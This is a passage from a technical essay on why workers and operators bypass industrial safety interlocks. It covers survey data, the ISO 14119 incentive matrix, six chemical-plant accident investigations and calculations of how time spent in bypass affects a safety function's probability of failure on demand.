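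Operators in a process plant need a quick way to check a warning, such as a second measurement on the same screen. Such a check helps more with alarms than with trips. An operator who can prove that a trip was false may trust the next one more, but by then the heater has shut down and production has been lost.

### When a safeguard blocks the work

People also bypass protections that work as designed. A typical safeguard on a machine tool is a door with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens it. This is also a conjunctive interlock, because the machine runs only while every door is closed. Its trips aren't false, since a door really is open. But a technician who has to see why a part keeps jamming may need the machine to move with the door open.

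Such a switch can be easy to defeat. Many door switches sense a separate metal key, the actuator, fixed to the door. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that workers can get a second actuator as a spare part or unscrew the one on the door. With an actuator in the switch, the machine behaves as though the door were closed.

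The German insurers have studied how often workers bypass protective devices. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) gives a full description of the first study, in which researchers collected general estimates from safety experts and detailed reports on machines that someone had tampered with. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports the results of 940 general questionnaires and 202 detailed ones. The experts estimated that workers in metalworking companies had defeated 37 per cent of protective devices, 14 per cent permanently and 23 per cent temporarily.

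In the detailed cases, workers often could not see the process well enough with the guard in place, and some special operating modes were unusable without tampering. Old equipment was not the main cause. When the report appeared, Lüken said that the great majority of the machines were recent and carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool* gives the share with a CE mark as only 50 per cent, but even that share is too high to blame the tampering mainly on machines built before the rules.

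The second survey, reported in DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, ran from 2020 to 2022 and had 839 respondents. They estimated that 27.2 per cent of machines had defeated safeguards, 17.2 per cent temporarily and 10 per cent permanently. The estimate was 22.4 per cent in the raw materials and chemical sector and 39.6 per cent in wood and metalworking.

When asked which tasks most often led to defeating safeguards, 63.3 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance, 52.1 per cent set-up and adjustment, and 51.1 per cent repair. Of the respondents, 45.4 per cent said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as interlocked doors, while 14.9 per cent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone reaches through a beam. According to DGUV, this is because people generally find these devices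 less of a hindrance.

All of these figures are estimates by experts, most of them safety professionals, not counts of machines. DGUV recruited the 839 respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. The figures also cover only machinery, so the chemical sector's 22.4 per cent refers to machines in chemical companies and does not measure how many safety instrumented functions are bypassed in process plants.

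The two surveys' figures for defeating, 37 per cent in 2006 and 27 per cent later, measure different things, so they do not show a decline. The 2006 figure is a share of protective devices in metalworking, although DGUV presented it as a share of machines in its press release. The later figure is a share of machines in all sectors, and its estimate for wood and metalworking alone is slightly above 37 per cent. When asked about the past ten years, however, 57.3 per cent of respondents thought that defeating had become less common and 18.5 per cent thought it had become more common.

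### Assessing the incentive to bypass

The insurers' research institute developed a matrix that helps a designer or plant owner look for incentives to bypass protections before anyone acts on them. The matrix is now part of the machine safety standard EN ISO 14119, whose current edition is CEN's *Safety of machinery* (2025). DGUV's *MaSeM*, a free web application, automates the method. DGUV advises that only people familiar with the machine's operation fill it in.

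Each row of the matrix is a task, such as changing a tool or removing metal chips. In the version on *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster by the safety equipment maker Pilz, the assessor first records which operating modes allow the task and whether a worker can do it without defeating the safeguard. The assessor then rates what the worker would gain by defeating the safeguard, such as speed, a better view, higher precision, less physical effort or fewer interruptions. Each gain gets a 0 for none, a + for minor or a ++ for substantial.

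For example, a technician manually troubleshooting a lathe whose feeder keeps jamming needs to watch the feeder move, but opening the door stops it. The ratings below are invented to show how the method works. The right-hand column assumes that the manufacturer adds a service mode, in which the feeder moves slowly with the door open while the technician holds down an enabling switch.

| Entry in the matrix | Automatic mode only | Service mode added |
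|---|---|---|
| Does the machine permit the task in any mode? | no | yes |
| Is it possible without defeating the switch? | no | yes |
| Better view | ++ | 0 |
| Faster work | ++ | + |
| Fewer interruptions | + | + |

According to DGUV's *A new app* (2018), the two "no" answers in the first case mean that the machine is unsafe, however the assessor rates the benefits. A technician who obeyed an instruction not to tamper could not do the job.

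The service mode makes the task possible and removes the largest benefit of tampering. Some incentive remains because the feeder moves more slowly than in automatic mode, and DGUV treats even the smallest benefit as a sign of an incentive. The designer should next try to reduce that incentive, perhaps with a feeder that jams less often. If that fails, the standard requires measures that make defeating the interlock harder, such as a switch that responds only to its own coded actuator.

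Marathon's staged flame trip applies the same idea to a fired heater, because it lets operators light the burners without bypassing the interlock.

The matrix works best for safeguards that get in the way of work. It has no column for distrust after false trips or for a manager's attitude. The Canadian tool in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool* considers a wider range of incentives and estimates how likely a bypass is. Five safety practitioners tried it on 18 machines in four Quebec plants and gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82 per cent. The score shows they found it usable, but the trial did not measure whether bypassing became less common.

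### Time pressure

A worker may bypass a safeguard that permits the job but slows it down. If the proper procedure adds two minutes to clearing a jam and the machine jams 15 times a shift, defeating the door switch saves half an hour every shift. If each jam cleared with the switch defeated carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury, a worker who clears 3,300 jams over 220 shifts has about a 97 per cent chance of getting through the year unhurt.

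Judging by that worker's experience, the shortcut seems safe, but a company with 200 such workers would expect between six and seven injuries a year. Everyone on the shift can see the time saved but not the risk, which is visible only across the whole company.

In the cases Lüken and colleagues studied, tampering let people work faster and often had no negative consequences for them. Operators also rated the added danger much lower than inspectors did.

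Time pressure can also strengthen distrust. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students in the groups with mostly false alarms ignored many of them and completed more orders than students whose alarms were mostly true. Ignoring a doubtful alarm freed time for work that earned points. Manzey and colleagues also cite work by Bliss and Dunn in which a heavier workload made the cry-wolf effect stronger. An operator who would check a suspect reading on a quiet night may override it while restarting a unit, when many other tasks are waiting.

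According to DGUV's 2025 guide, machine faults create an additional incentive to defeat safeguards, because someone has to reach in each time a fault occurs. Some workers also defeat safeguards to put off replacing worn parts. A company could therefore reduce bypassing by repairing faulty equipment, such as a feeder, without changing the interlock.

### What managers tolerate

A bypass that saves production time benefits the manager as well as the worker. In the 2020–2022 survey, 50.7 per cent of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard, while 16.9 per cent said this had never happened.

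| | Managers tolerated defeating | Managers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence on whether safeguards are defeated, and in *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* it calls the link statistically significant. A manager who ignores an open guard signals to the crew that output matters more than the rule. But the survey can't show how much of the link is due to managers' influence. The survey question was whether a superior had known about a defeated safeguard, and DGUV counts that knowledge as tolerance. Managers have more chances to notice defeating where it is common, so their knowledge could partly be a result of frequent defeating rather than a cause. The group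 without tolerance is also small, at about 140 people.

Company size may also explain part of the gap. Respondents from companies with fewer than 50 employees estimated that 37.1 per cent of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 23.1 per cent in large companies. They were also more likely to report that a manager had known about the defeat (59.1 per cent compared with 45 per cent). Small companies gave less thought to the problem when they bought machines, so their workers may have had safeguards that were more awkward to use.

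Tolerance of bypassing can begin before a machine enters service. About one in five respondents had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat safeguards, usually during installation, test runs or commissioning. In several cases the fitters explained how to do it, or the machine came with a substitute actuator. An operator who receives a new machine with the means to defeat its door switch has little reason to think anyone will object.

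## What the records of bypassed interlocks show

Surveys give an idea of how common bypassing is, but accident investigations are the best source on how it leads to harm. Published accounts of six accidents between 1999 and 2018 describe which protection was off, who had disabled it and, in most cases, why. The accidents killed seven people and injured more than 60.

### Bayer CropScience, 2008

The fullest account is the CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), on an explosion at a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, on 28 August 2008. Two workers died, and eight others received treatment for possible exposure to toxic chemicals. Authorities advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors for over three hours.

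The unit made methomyl, an insecticide. Its solvent recovery left a flammable waste liquid that normally contained about 22 per cent methomyl. The plant had to reduce this to about 0.5 per cent before burning the waste in its boilers. It did so in the residue treater, a 4,500-gallon pressure vessel that held solvent at about 135 °C. As the waste trickled in, the solvent diluted it and the methomyl broke down almost as fast as it arrived. In a cold vessel, the methomyl would accumulate. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down, and it breaks down faster as it gets hotter, so if a large amount began to warm up, the reaction could run out of control.

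The valve that fed waste into the vessel could therefore open only if three conditions held:

- The temperature in the vessel was at or above its minimum.
- The pressure was below its maximum.
- Solvent was circulating through the loop that heated, cooled and mixed the contents.

Engineers had originally set the minimum solvent temperature at 85 °C, but the methomyl did not break down well enough, so they raised it to 135 °C and added a heater. More than one operator told the CSB that the heater could reach only about 130 °C. At start-up, some operators therefore bypassed the temperature interlock and opened the feed valve by hand when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees short, and heat from the first methomyl made up the difference. This method had worked before, and it became a habit.

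In August 2008 Bayer was restarting the unit after a long outage, during which it had replaced the vessel and installed a new control system. The staff skipped filling the vessel with solvent and heating it. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock, and the programmers of the new control system had left the flow interlock bypassed. At about 4 a.m. an operator opened the feed valve by hand, and waste began to flow into the nearly empty vessel.

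The waste was also much stronger than usual, with up to 40 per cent methomyl, because a missing valve and a broken one had upset the mixture of solvents upstream. When an operator started the circulation pump at 6:14 p.m., the liquid was at 60 to 65 °C, at least 70 degrees too cold. It then warmed steadily. The heater's steam valve was closed and the heat was coming from the decomposing chemicals, but the control-room operator took the warming as a sign that the heater was working. A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a familiar problem on the old vessel, and sent two colleagues to check. The vessel burst at 10:33, and both died, one that night and the other 41 days later.

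Operators had earlier bypassed the interlock when the vessel was 5 to 10 degrees below the limit, but a bypass removes the limit entirely. If engineers had found a safe lower limit that the heater could reach, an interlock set to it would still have kept the valve closed on a cold vessel. A stronger heater would have removed the operators' reason for bypassing the interlock.

The CSB concluded that the runaway reaction resulted from departures from the written start-up procedure, including the bypassing of safety devices. It considered the temperature and flow interlocks the most important layer of protection against too much methomyl in the vessel. The other safeguards offered little protection. The relief device could protect the vessel from an external fire only if the contents were less than 2 per cent methomyl, but they were at least 40 per cent. Laboratory results took more than an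 hour, and the procedure did not require a sample of the waste going into the vessel.

Bayer's 2005 hazard review had missed all this because the team assumed that the interlocks stayed active in every mode of operation. The team considered a runaway reaction that would burst the vessel, but judged the temperature interlock and the written procedure to be sufficient protection and recommended nothing more. It was apparently unaware that the heater was inadequate. The team covered 37 sections of the unit in 12 meeting days of about six hours each, or roughly two hours per section. A 1994 review had also relied on the interlocks.

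Bypassing the temperature interlock was supposed to require a password that control-room operators did not have, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome safety systems during start-up. Higher management did not know that some operators bypassed critical interlocks or that they seldom used the written procedure, which ran to more than 1,000 pages. Managers had set no deadline for the restart, but stocks of methomyl were running low, and the staff knew that another product depended on it.

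An earlier explosion in the same unit killed one worker in 1993, under a previous owner. The investigators recommended stricter control of nuisance alarms and new procedures for bypassing interlocks, including temporary bypasses at start-up. After the 2008 accident, Bayer commissioned an independent study of its control rooms and reported that it had carried out all the improvements, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*.

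### A furnace with two bypasses

The operators at Bayer seem to have been right that the plant could not meet the condition. Operators at a Dutch refinery believed something similar about a start-up timer, but they were wrong.

AIChE's *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), a one-page bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a furnace fire in August 2017. The furnace was in a naphtha-processing unit at ExxonMobil's Rotterdam refinery. Openbaar Ministerie's *Feitenrelaas bij persbericht* (2023), a statement of facts by the Dutch public prosecutors, dates the fire to 21 August.

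The furnace had the same low-flow trip as the fired heater described earlier. Operators may need to bypass such a trip while they establish flow. The refinery had recognised the danger of leaving such a bypass on, and several years before the fire it programmed a timer that ended the bypass after five minutes at low flow. But it left the older, untimed switches in place beside the equipment. Operators felt that five minutes was too short and kept using those switches without following the company's bypass procedure.

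One of these bypasses was active when the flow stopped. The burners kept firing, a tube overheated and burst, and more than 100 tonnes of flammable liquid escaped and burned in the furnace. Nobody was hurt, but the company had to replace the furnace, and the unit was down for about a year.

After the fire, the refinery's technical staff studied the timers and concluded that five minutes was enough. They also changed every untimed switch to require a supervisor's key. A study before the fire could have shown the operators that they had enough time. If it had shown that they needed more, the company could have lengthened the timer. Either result would have weakened the case for the old switches.

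Besides the bypass, IChemE lists poor monitoring during abnormal operation and poor communication about the maintenance of a standby pump as causes. SINTEF's *Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics*, which summarises the Dutch Safety Board's investigation, singles out a flood of alarms in the two highest priority classes, at several times the accepted maximum. With the trip bypassed, the furnace depended on an operator noticing the loss of flow, and so many alarms made that less likely.

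IChemE and AIChE disagree about bypassing trips during start-up. IChemE advises keeping safety-critical trips on except for maintenance and testing, "regardless of inconvenience". AIChE's *Bypassing a Safety System Can Have Serious Consequences* (2017) accepts a few other uses, including a bypass during start-up if the approved procedure provides other safeguards and strict limits on time and operating conditions. Without that exception, designers would have to build the start-up conditions into the interlock, as Marathon did with its staged flame trip.

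### Three layers disabled at an alumina plant

AIChE's *Safety is built in layers. Make sure they are in place* (2019) describes a 1999 explosion that injured 29 people at an unnamed plant processing alumina, the raw material for aluminium. The date and number of injuries match the explosion at Kaiser Aluminum's refinery in Gramercy, Louisiana, which occurred at 5:17 a.m. on 5 July 1999, according to MSHA, the US mine safety agency.

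Steam pressure pushed a hot, caustic slurry through a series of vessels, and the slurry tended to solidify if it stopped moving. The staff had found several ways to keep it moving, and each of them disabled a protection:

- Operators ran the pressure control in manual mode so that they could apply extra pressure.
- The high-pressure interlock was in bypass, which let them exceed the design pressure.
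- Someone had disabled relief valves because they leaked after earlier openings.

A power failure then stopped the pumps while the boilers continued to supply steam. Pressure built for about half an hour until a vessel burst. According to The Spokesman-Review, the mine safety agency found that Kaiser had condoned operating above the maximum pressure and had allowed the relief systems to be disabled. The agency cited the company for 21 violations.

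Three independent layers that each fail in one demand out of ten would together miss only one demand in a thousand. At this plant, the desire to keep the slurry moving had weakened all three. If bypassing disables all three at once for a tenth of the time, they miss at least one demand in ten, a hundred times as many. A shared motive for bypassing is therefore a common cause of failure that a reliability calculation based on equipment failures will not include.

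The leaking relief valves had probably opened correctly in response to high pressure. AIChE notes that a relief valve may not close fully after it has opened, and that safeguards are typically designed for less than one real demand a year. A plant that triggers them more often may have a fault in its process design, which a more reliable valve would not correct.

### The wrong reactor at Illiopolis

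On 23 April 2004 an explosion at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and severely injured three. The plant made PVC in batches from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical. After each batch, an operator washed out the reactor and drained it through a valve at the bottom. An interlock held this valve closed whenever the pressure in the reactor exceeded 10 pounds per square inch (psi).

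The CSB's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructs what probably happened. An operator was cleaning reactor D306 and went to the floor below to drain it, but walked by mistake to reactor D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four. D310 was in the middle of a batch, at about 70 psi, so its bottom valve would not open. The operator apparently believed the valve was faulty, so he disconnected its air hoses and forced it open with an emergency air hose. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped and exploded within minutes.

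The operator died, so the CSB relied on the positions of the valves and hoses, the state of the two reactors and the survivors' accounts to infer why he used the hose.

The hose was there because the interlock blocked an emergency procedure. If a reactor overheated, the plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, wanted operators to connect it to an empty reactor, which would lower the pressure and avoid a release that the company would have to report. But the interlock held the bottom valve closed when the pressure was high, so Borden fitted quick connectors that let an operator bypass it.

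The written procedure required a supervisor's permission to use the hose, but the supervisor did not have to be present. Asking was also inconvenient because operators did not normally carry radios, and the instruments that would have shown the reactor's state were upstairs. After buying the plant in 2002, Formosa had abolished the post of group leader, a senior worker in each area who used to help with such problems. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, most people checked a doubtful alarm when checking took 8 to 14 seconds, but operators at Illiopolis had to climb the stairs to check why a valve would not open.

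Borden's 1992 hazard review recommended that the bypass require a supervisor's key and that a supervisor witness its use, but neither company made these changes. A second review in 1999 identified the severe consequences of emptying the wrong reactor but accepted the interlock, procedures and training as adequate protection. In February 2004 another operator used the hose without permission and transferred the contents of a working reactor, which released vinyl chloride from the plant but did not cause an explosion. Formosa set a 1 April deadline for redesigning the bypass. The staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the fatal explosion occurred 22 days after the deadline.

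Formosa's safeguards against emptying the wrong reactor failed elsewhere too. At its plant in Delaware City, each bottom valve had two locks, which were meant to require two people's agreement. The cleaning operator had one key and the control-room operator had the other. In May 2005 the control-room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room, as the company's policy required, and so never saw which reactor the cleaning operator was opening. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

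### The skipped gas washes at Sterigenics

Four months after the Illiopolis explosion, on 19 August 2004, another bypass led to an explosion at a Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California. Flying glass injured four workers, and the damage disrupted operations for nine months. The plant sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that can burn at any concentration above 2.6 per cent in air.

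According to the CSB's *Sterigenics* (2006), the system filled a sealed chamber with the gas in each cycle, then pumped most of it out. It then washed the chamber several times by letting in nitrogen or air and pumping it out again. An operator could open the door slightly only after these gas washes. Opening it started a ventilation flow from the chamber to a pollution control device with an open flame. Door interlocks and an automatic control sequence enforced this order, but anyone with a manager's password could override them.

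Early that morning the control system reported a failure to inject gas into one chamber. Operators stopped the cycle, and two maintenance technicians later ran tests and found nothing wrong. For the last test they injected 125 pounds of ethylene oxide into the chamber, which contained no products. They were eager to return the chamber to service and asked the maintenance supervisor whether they could skip the gas washes. The supervisor agreed and told one of them the password.

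The first evacuation removes only 55 to 60 per cent of the gas, but the technicians and the supervisor believed that the washes only removed gas the products had absorbed, so an empty chamber would not need them. About 50 pounds of gas remained, at a concentration of roughly 18 per cent. When a technician opened the door, the gas flowed to the flame and ignited, and the fire travelled back through the duct to the chamber. Gas detectors in the building sounded an alarm, but too late for anyone to shut down the flame. Nobody was near the chamber, where three to seven people normally worked.

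The CSB interviewed ten employees about the washes, and only the managers and senior engineers among them knew that an empty chamber needed the washes too. The override required a password, but the supervisor who held it was making the same mistake as the technicians, so his approval added no protection. They could all have seen their mistake from a meter showing the gas concentration in the chamber, but the plant had none. The CSB listed the lack of engineering controls and the failure to understand the hazard among the causes.

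As at Bayer, the hazard review had relied on the automatic controls. In 1993 it considered what would happen if someone opened a door with gas still inside, and listed the consequence as "no effect" because the control system would prevent harm. In 1997 an operator at a sister plant opened the wrong chamber mid-cycle and caused an explosion. The company thought this could not happen at Ontario, where the chambers were automated.

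### The interlock left off at Kuraray

An ethylene fire at Kuraray's plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, injured 23 workers on 19 May 2018. Operators had been starting up a reactor after maintenance. They needed to transfer a methanol flush out of it, but a manual valve that should have been open was closed. While looking for the reason the transfer had failed, they disabled an interlock that responded to very high reactor pressure and other abnormal conditions. They continued the start-up without restoring it.

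According to the CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022), the interlock should have responded to high pressure by fully opening a valve to send chilled liquid through a heat exchanger, which would have lowered the pressure. Instead, the pressure kept rising until the relief valve opened. The relief pipe pointed sideways, and more than a ton of ethylene blew towards contractors working nearby. Their welding probably ignited it.

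The CSB treats the sideways pipe as the cause of the accident and the disabled interlock as one of many contributing failures. If the pipe had pointed upward, the same bypass would probably have led to a release without injuries. On the morning of the fire, the control-room operators were receiving about 160 alarms an hour, or 27 every ten minutes, which EEMUA 191 rates as hard to cope with even after an upset.

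Kuraray had a procedure for bypassing interlocks, but its staff did not use it. A bypass can outlast its original reason if nobody is assigned to end it. The CSB cites guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety that attributes many such lapses to forgetfulness and shift changes.

### How many of these accidents began with false trips?

The reasons overlap, so the table separates the main reason for each bypass from the others that played a part.

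| Accident | Main reason for the bypass | Also involved |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer, 2008 | A condition that normal work could not meet | Bypass left in place, pressure to restart |
| Rotterdam, 2017 | A time limit that operators thought they could not meet | An older bypass still available |
| Gramercy, 1999 | A pressure limit that got in the way of production | Leaking relief valves |
| Illiopolis, 2004 | Mistaken diagnosis | A bypass that was easy to use and hard to detect |
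| Sterigenics, 2004 | Haste | Mistaken belief about the gas washes |
| Kuraray, 2018 | Bypass left in place after troubleshooting | Alarm overload |

In three of the six accidents, people bypassed the interlock to get past a limit that obstructed normal work, or that they believed obstructed it. Frequent false trips were not the main reason for the bypass in any of the six.

False trips played a part at Bayer, though not at the feed valve. Two centrifuges separated the methomyl crystals from the solvent, and a faulty relay in the new control system falsely tripped them whenever both ran together. A high-level interlock also correctly kept stopping the centrifuges, because the methomyl was staying dissolved instead of forming crystals and too much liquid was collecting. The operators thought the two problems were linked. They bypassed the high-level interlock through a supervisor's open login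 and ran the centrifuges by hand.

Of the six cases, this is the clearest example of false trips making real ones look false. The high-level trips were a sign of the upset that sent nearly twice the usual concentration of methomyl to the residue treater. If the operators had understood them, they might have stopped in time. But the CSB attributes the explosion mainly to the bypassed interlocks on the feed valve, and it doesn't indicate that those interlocks had tripped falsely.

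Bayer also had an analyser that sampled the air around the unit for methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. It began giving false readings when it malfunctioned in May 2008 and was still out of service on the night of the explosion. Staff in the emergency centre did not know this and took the lack of any detection as evidence that no gas had escaped. This was a case of delayed repair rather than of people disabling a working device because it was a nuisance.

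At Sterigenics, the first alert may have been false, since neither the operators nor the technicians found a fault. It led to the test cycle that ended in the explosion. The technicians skipped the washes after they had finished looking for the alert's cause, not because they distrusted it.

Industry guidance recognises unreliable interlocks as a motive for bypassing them. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, as the CSB quotes it, lists six reasons for defeating an interlock, one of which is to "alleviate an intermittent fault". The others are maintenance, troubleshooting, tuning the process, higher production and convenience. The list does not show how common each reason is.

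The smoke alarm trials show that false alarms lead some people to disable a protection, and the six accidents show that a disabled protection can contribute to a disaster. None of the six shows the whole sequence, in which repeated false trips lead people to bypass an interlock and an accident follows that the same interlock would have prevented. The sequence remains plausible, but these cases better support the warning that an interlock that blocks necessary work gives people a reason to bypass it, even if it never trips falsely.

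### What the accident record leaves out

The six accidents are a small, non-random sample. Even in a random sample of six, finding no case of a particular kind would be compatible with a true share of up to 39 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Other accidents may well show the full sequence.

A larger problem is that investigators see only the bypasses that ended badly. The CSB investigates chemical releases that cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. Nobody counted how often operators at Bayer had fed a vessel that was a few degrees too cold and had an ordinary start-up, so the explosion cannot show whether the practice led to an accident once in ten start-ups or once in a thousand. Approved bypasses during maintenance and start-up also enter the accident record only if something goes wrong.

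The same filter can distort the comparison between reasons for bypassing. At Bayer, Illiopolis and Sterigenics, the protections were correctly blocking the step that led to the explosion, so the danger was already present when someone overrode them. A person who bypasses an interlock because it trips falsely usually does so while the plant is healthy, and an accident can then follow only if a real demand occurs before someone restores the protection. If demands come once in ten years, a month-long bypass has less than a 1 per cent chance of coinciding with one.

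Suppose an industry had 100 such month-long bypasses and two others in which someone overrode a correct refusal. Suppose also that every demand during the month-long bypasses led to an accident, and that half of the overrides did. The expected number of accidents would be 0.83 from the month-long bypasses and 1 from the overrides. False trips would have prompted 98 per cent of the bypasses but caused fewer than half of the accidents. The figures are invented, but they show how false trips could be a leading reason for bypassing and still seldom appear in accident reports.

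Near misses would give a better picture, but they rarely become public. The unauthorised use of the air hose at Illiopolis in February 2004 closely resembled the events that led to the explosion in April. It appears in a public report only because five people later died at the same plant. Some bypasses leave no trace even for the company. The CSB found that nobody could have detected the use of the hose afterwards, and that an unauthorised bypass was more likely because the operator knew this.

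The stated reasons also vary in reliability. At Bayer and Sterigenics they come from interviews with people who took part or worked alongside those who did, and who had cause to worry about blame. A worker may find it easier to mention a weak heater than to admit being in a hurry. At Illiopolis the reason is an inference about a man who died. The bulletins on Rotterdam and Gramercy summarize long investigations in a page, which makes a single motive look clearer than it may have been.

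A company can respond to false trips with a formal design change instead of a bypass, by raising the trip limit, lengthening the delay or removing the interlock. If an accident follows years later, investigators will find no bypassed interlock. They will have to search old design records to learn whether false trips were the reason the plant's protection was reduced.

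## What a bypass costs and how it is controlled

A function in bypass cannot respond to a demand, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1 until someone restores it. Suppose it spends a fraction b of the year in bypass, and that demands are equally likely at any moment. Its effective PFD for the year is then:

effective PFD = b + (1 − b) × PFD

*Using IE and IPL Failure Rates to Establish Maximum Out of Service* (Bridges and Massello, 2025) uses the same formula. For a function with a PFD of 0.001 that spends 1 per cent of the year in bypass, about 88 hours, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. The function is eleven times as likely to miss a demand as it was designed to be, and it performs at SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. Better equipment would hardly help, because the total can never fall below b, the fraction of time spent in bypass. Halving the PFD to 0.0005 would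 lower the effective value only to 0.0105.

A design calculation can easily leave this time out. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that PFD can also mean the average share of a test interval during which the function is unavailable. They count known downtime only if the plant keeps running during the repair. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010) lists "downtime unavailability" separately from PFD, so an engineer who reports only the PFD may omit it.

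### When bypassing cancels the benefit of a second sensor

In the earlier example, adding a second sensor that could trip the plant alone lowered the PFD from 0.010 to 0.0006 and raised false trips from 0.05 to 0.10 a year. Suppose operators never bypass the single-sensor function, but the extra false trips lead them to bypass the two-sensor one for a fraction b of the year. The two designs are equally safe when:

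b + (1 − b) × 0.0006 = 0.010

This gives b = 0.0094, or 0.94 per cent of the year (82 hours). With more bypassing than that, the plant is less safe with two sensors than it was with one. If operators also bypass the single-sensor function, the benefit is cancelled when they bypass the two-sensor function for 82 hours a year longer.

A busy plant could exceed 82 hours of bypass in one long weekend of repairs. However, the second sensor adds only one false trip in 20 years, so each extra trip would have to cause about 69 days of bypass on average. That could happen if someone switched the function off after 38 per cent of the extra false trips and nobody noticed until the yearly proof test, half a year later on average.

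Other changes in voting leave a much smaller margin:

| Change in sensor voting | Extra false trips per year | Extra bypass per year that cancels the benefit | The same, per extra false trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 to 1oo2 | 0.05 | 82 hours | 69 days |
| 1oo2 to 1oo3 | 0.05 | 1 hour | 21 hours |
| 2oo3 to 1oo2 | 0.097 | 2 hours | 22 hours |

If each false trip from a third sensor led to one day of bypass, the 1oo3 group would be less safe than the 1oo2 group. The last row compares 1oo2 and 2oo3, the two arrangements that plants most often choose between. Without bypasses, 1oo2 misses slightly fewer demands than 2oo3, but a day of bypass after each extra false trip would make it miss more.

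### Bypasses during start-up

Demands are not equally likely at every moment, and many bypasses take place during start-up, when the process is unsteady. If demands come r times as often during the bypass as at other times, the share of demands that meet a bypassed function is:

q = r × b / (r × b + 1 − b)

In the formula for effective PFD, q then replaces b. The second sensor's benefit still disappears when q reaches 0.0094, but this now takes fewer hours of bypass. The threshold falls from 82 hours to 17 if r is 5, and to 7 if r is 12. These two values of r match the range for the hourly risk of start-up derived from Jarvis and Goddard's loss records, under two assumptions about how long start-ups last. They may overstate the demand rate, since some start-up losses happen because an interlock is off.

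The threshold can also be higher, because a technician may choose to calibrate a transmitter when the plant is steady. If demands are half as frequent at such times, it takes 163 hours of bypass to cancel the benefit.

### Do false trips lengthen bypasses?

The arithmetic assumes, without proof, that more false trips lead to more hours of bypass. Ye asserts this link but gives no measurement.

The closest field evidence comes from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE, 2025), which regulates US offshore oil and gas. Its inspectors visited five production platforms in the Gulf of America, each run by a different company. Some operators kept devices in bypass for long periods and blamed nuisance trips and alarms caused by weather and sea conditions. The bypassed devices included sump protection and emergency shutdown stations at the boat landing.

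This only weakly supports the assumption. BSEE gives neither the number of false trips nor the total hours in bypass, and operators may blame the weather when inspectors ask about a bypass they made for convenience. No published study appears to compare a function's trip rate with its time in bypass.

A plant with electronic records of bypasses and false trips could compare them, for example by counting bypass hours in the month before and the month after each false trip. Comparing yearly totals would be misleading because a bypassed function can't trip, so the functions that operators trust least might show the fewest false trips.

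### How long may a bypass last?

Clause 11.8.4 of IEC 61511 requires the plant to define a maximum time in bypass for repair or testing while the process keeps running, but it gives no number. In the Kenexis podcast, Marszal recommends taking the limit from the PFD calculation, so that a repair or test takes no longer than the engineer assumed. The usual repair time is 72 hours, which he says was chosen so that a device that fails on Friday evening can wait for Monday's day shift.

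But a limit on the length of each bypass does not limit the yearly total. Suppose a single channel has 0.04 detected dangerous failures a year. Bypassing it for a 72-hour repair after each one adds 0.0003 to the effective PFD. If the staff used the same 72-hour allowance four times a year, it would add 0.033, a hundred times as much, even though every bypass complied with the rule.

Bridges and Massello instead set a yearly limit on bypassing. They allow it until the effective PFD of a protective layer is about 3.2 times the nominal one. Plants commonly estimate PFD only to the nearest power of ten, and at that point the estimate would round up to the next power.

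| Nominal PFD | Longest bypass in one year |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 days |
| 0.01 | 8 days |
| 0.001 | 19 hours |

An earlier version, *Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed* (Bridges, 2022), rounded the factor to 3, which made the limits about a tenth shorter. Under that rule, a SIL 3 function counts as SIL 2 once its bypass exceeds 0.73 days.

Agreeing a limit in advance is meant to save work. At one client's site, with about 1,000 staff and ten production plants, risk assessments for temporary changes overwhelmed the people qualified to do them. Such a limit could replace many of these assessments, though the clause on substitute measures in IEC 61511 would still require a hazard analysis at some point.

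The method treats a tripling of the risk as no change and ignores when demands are likely. Its limits also depend heavily on the averaging period. Bridges and Massello let a company average over the test interval instead of a year, so with a five-year interval, a function with a PFD of 0.1 could be off for 400 days without breaking the rule. For relief valves, their limit is 8 days, though they acknowledge that the American pressure vessel code allows a bypass of up to 24 hours with added precautions.

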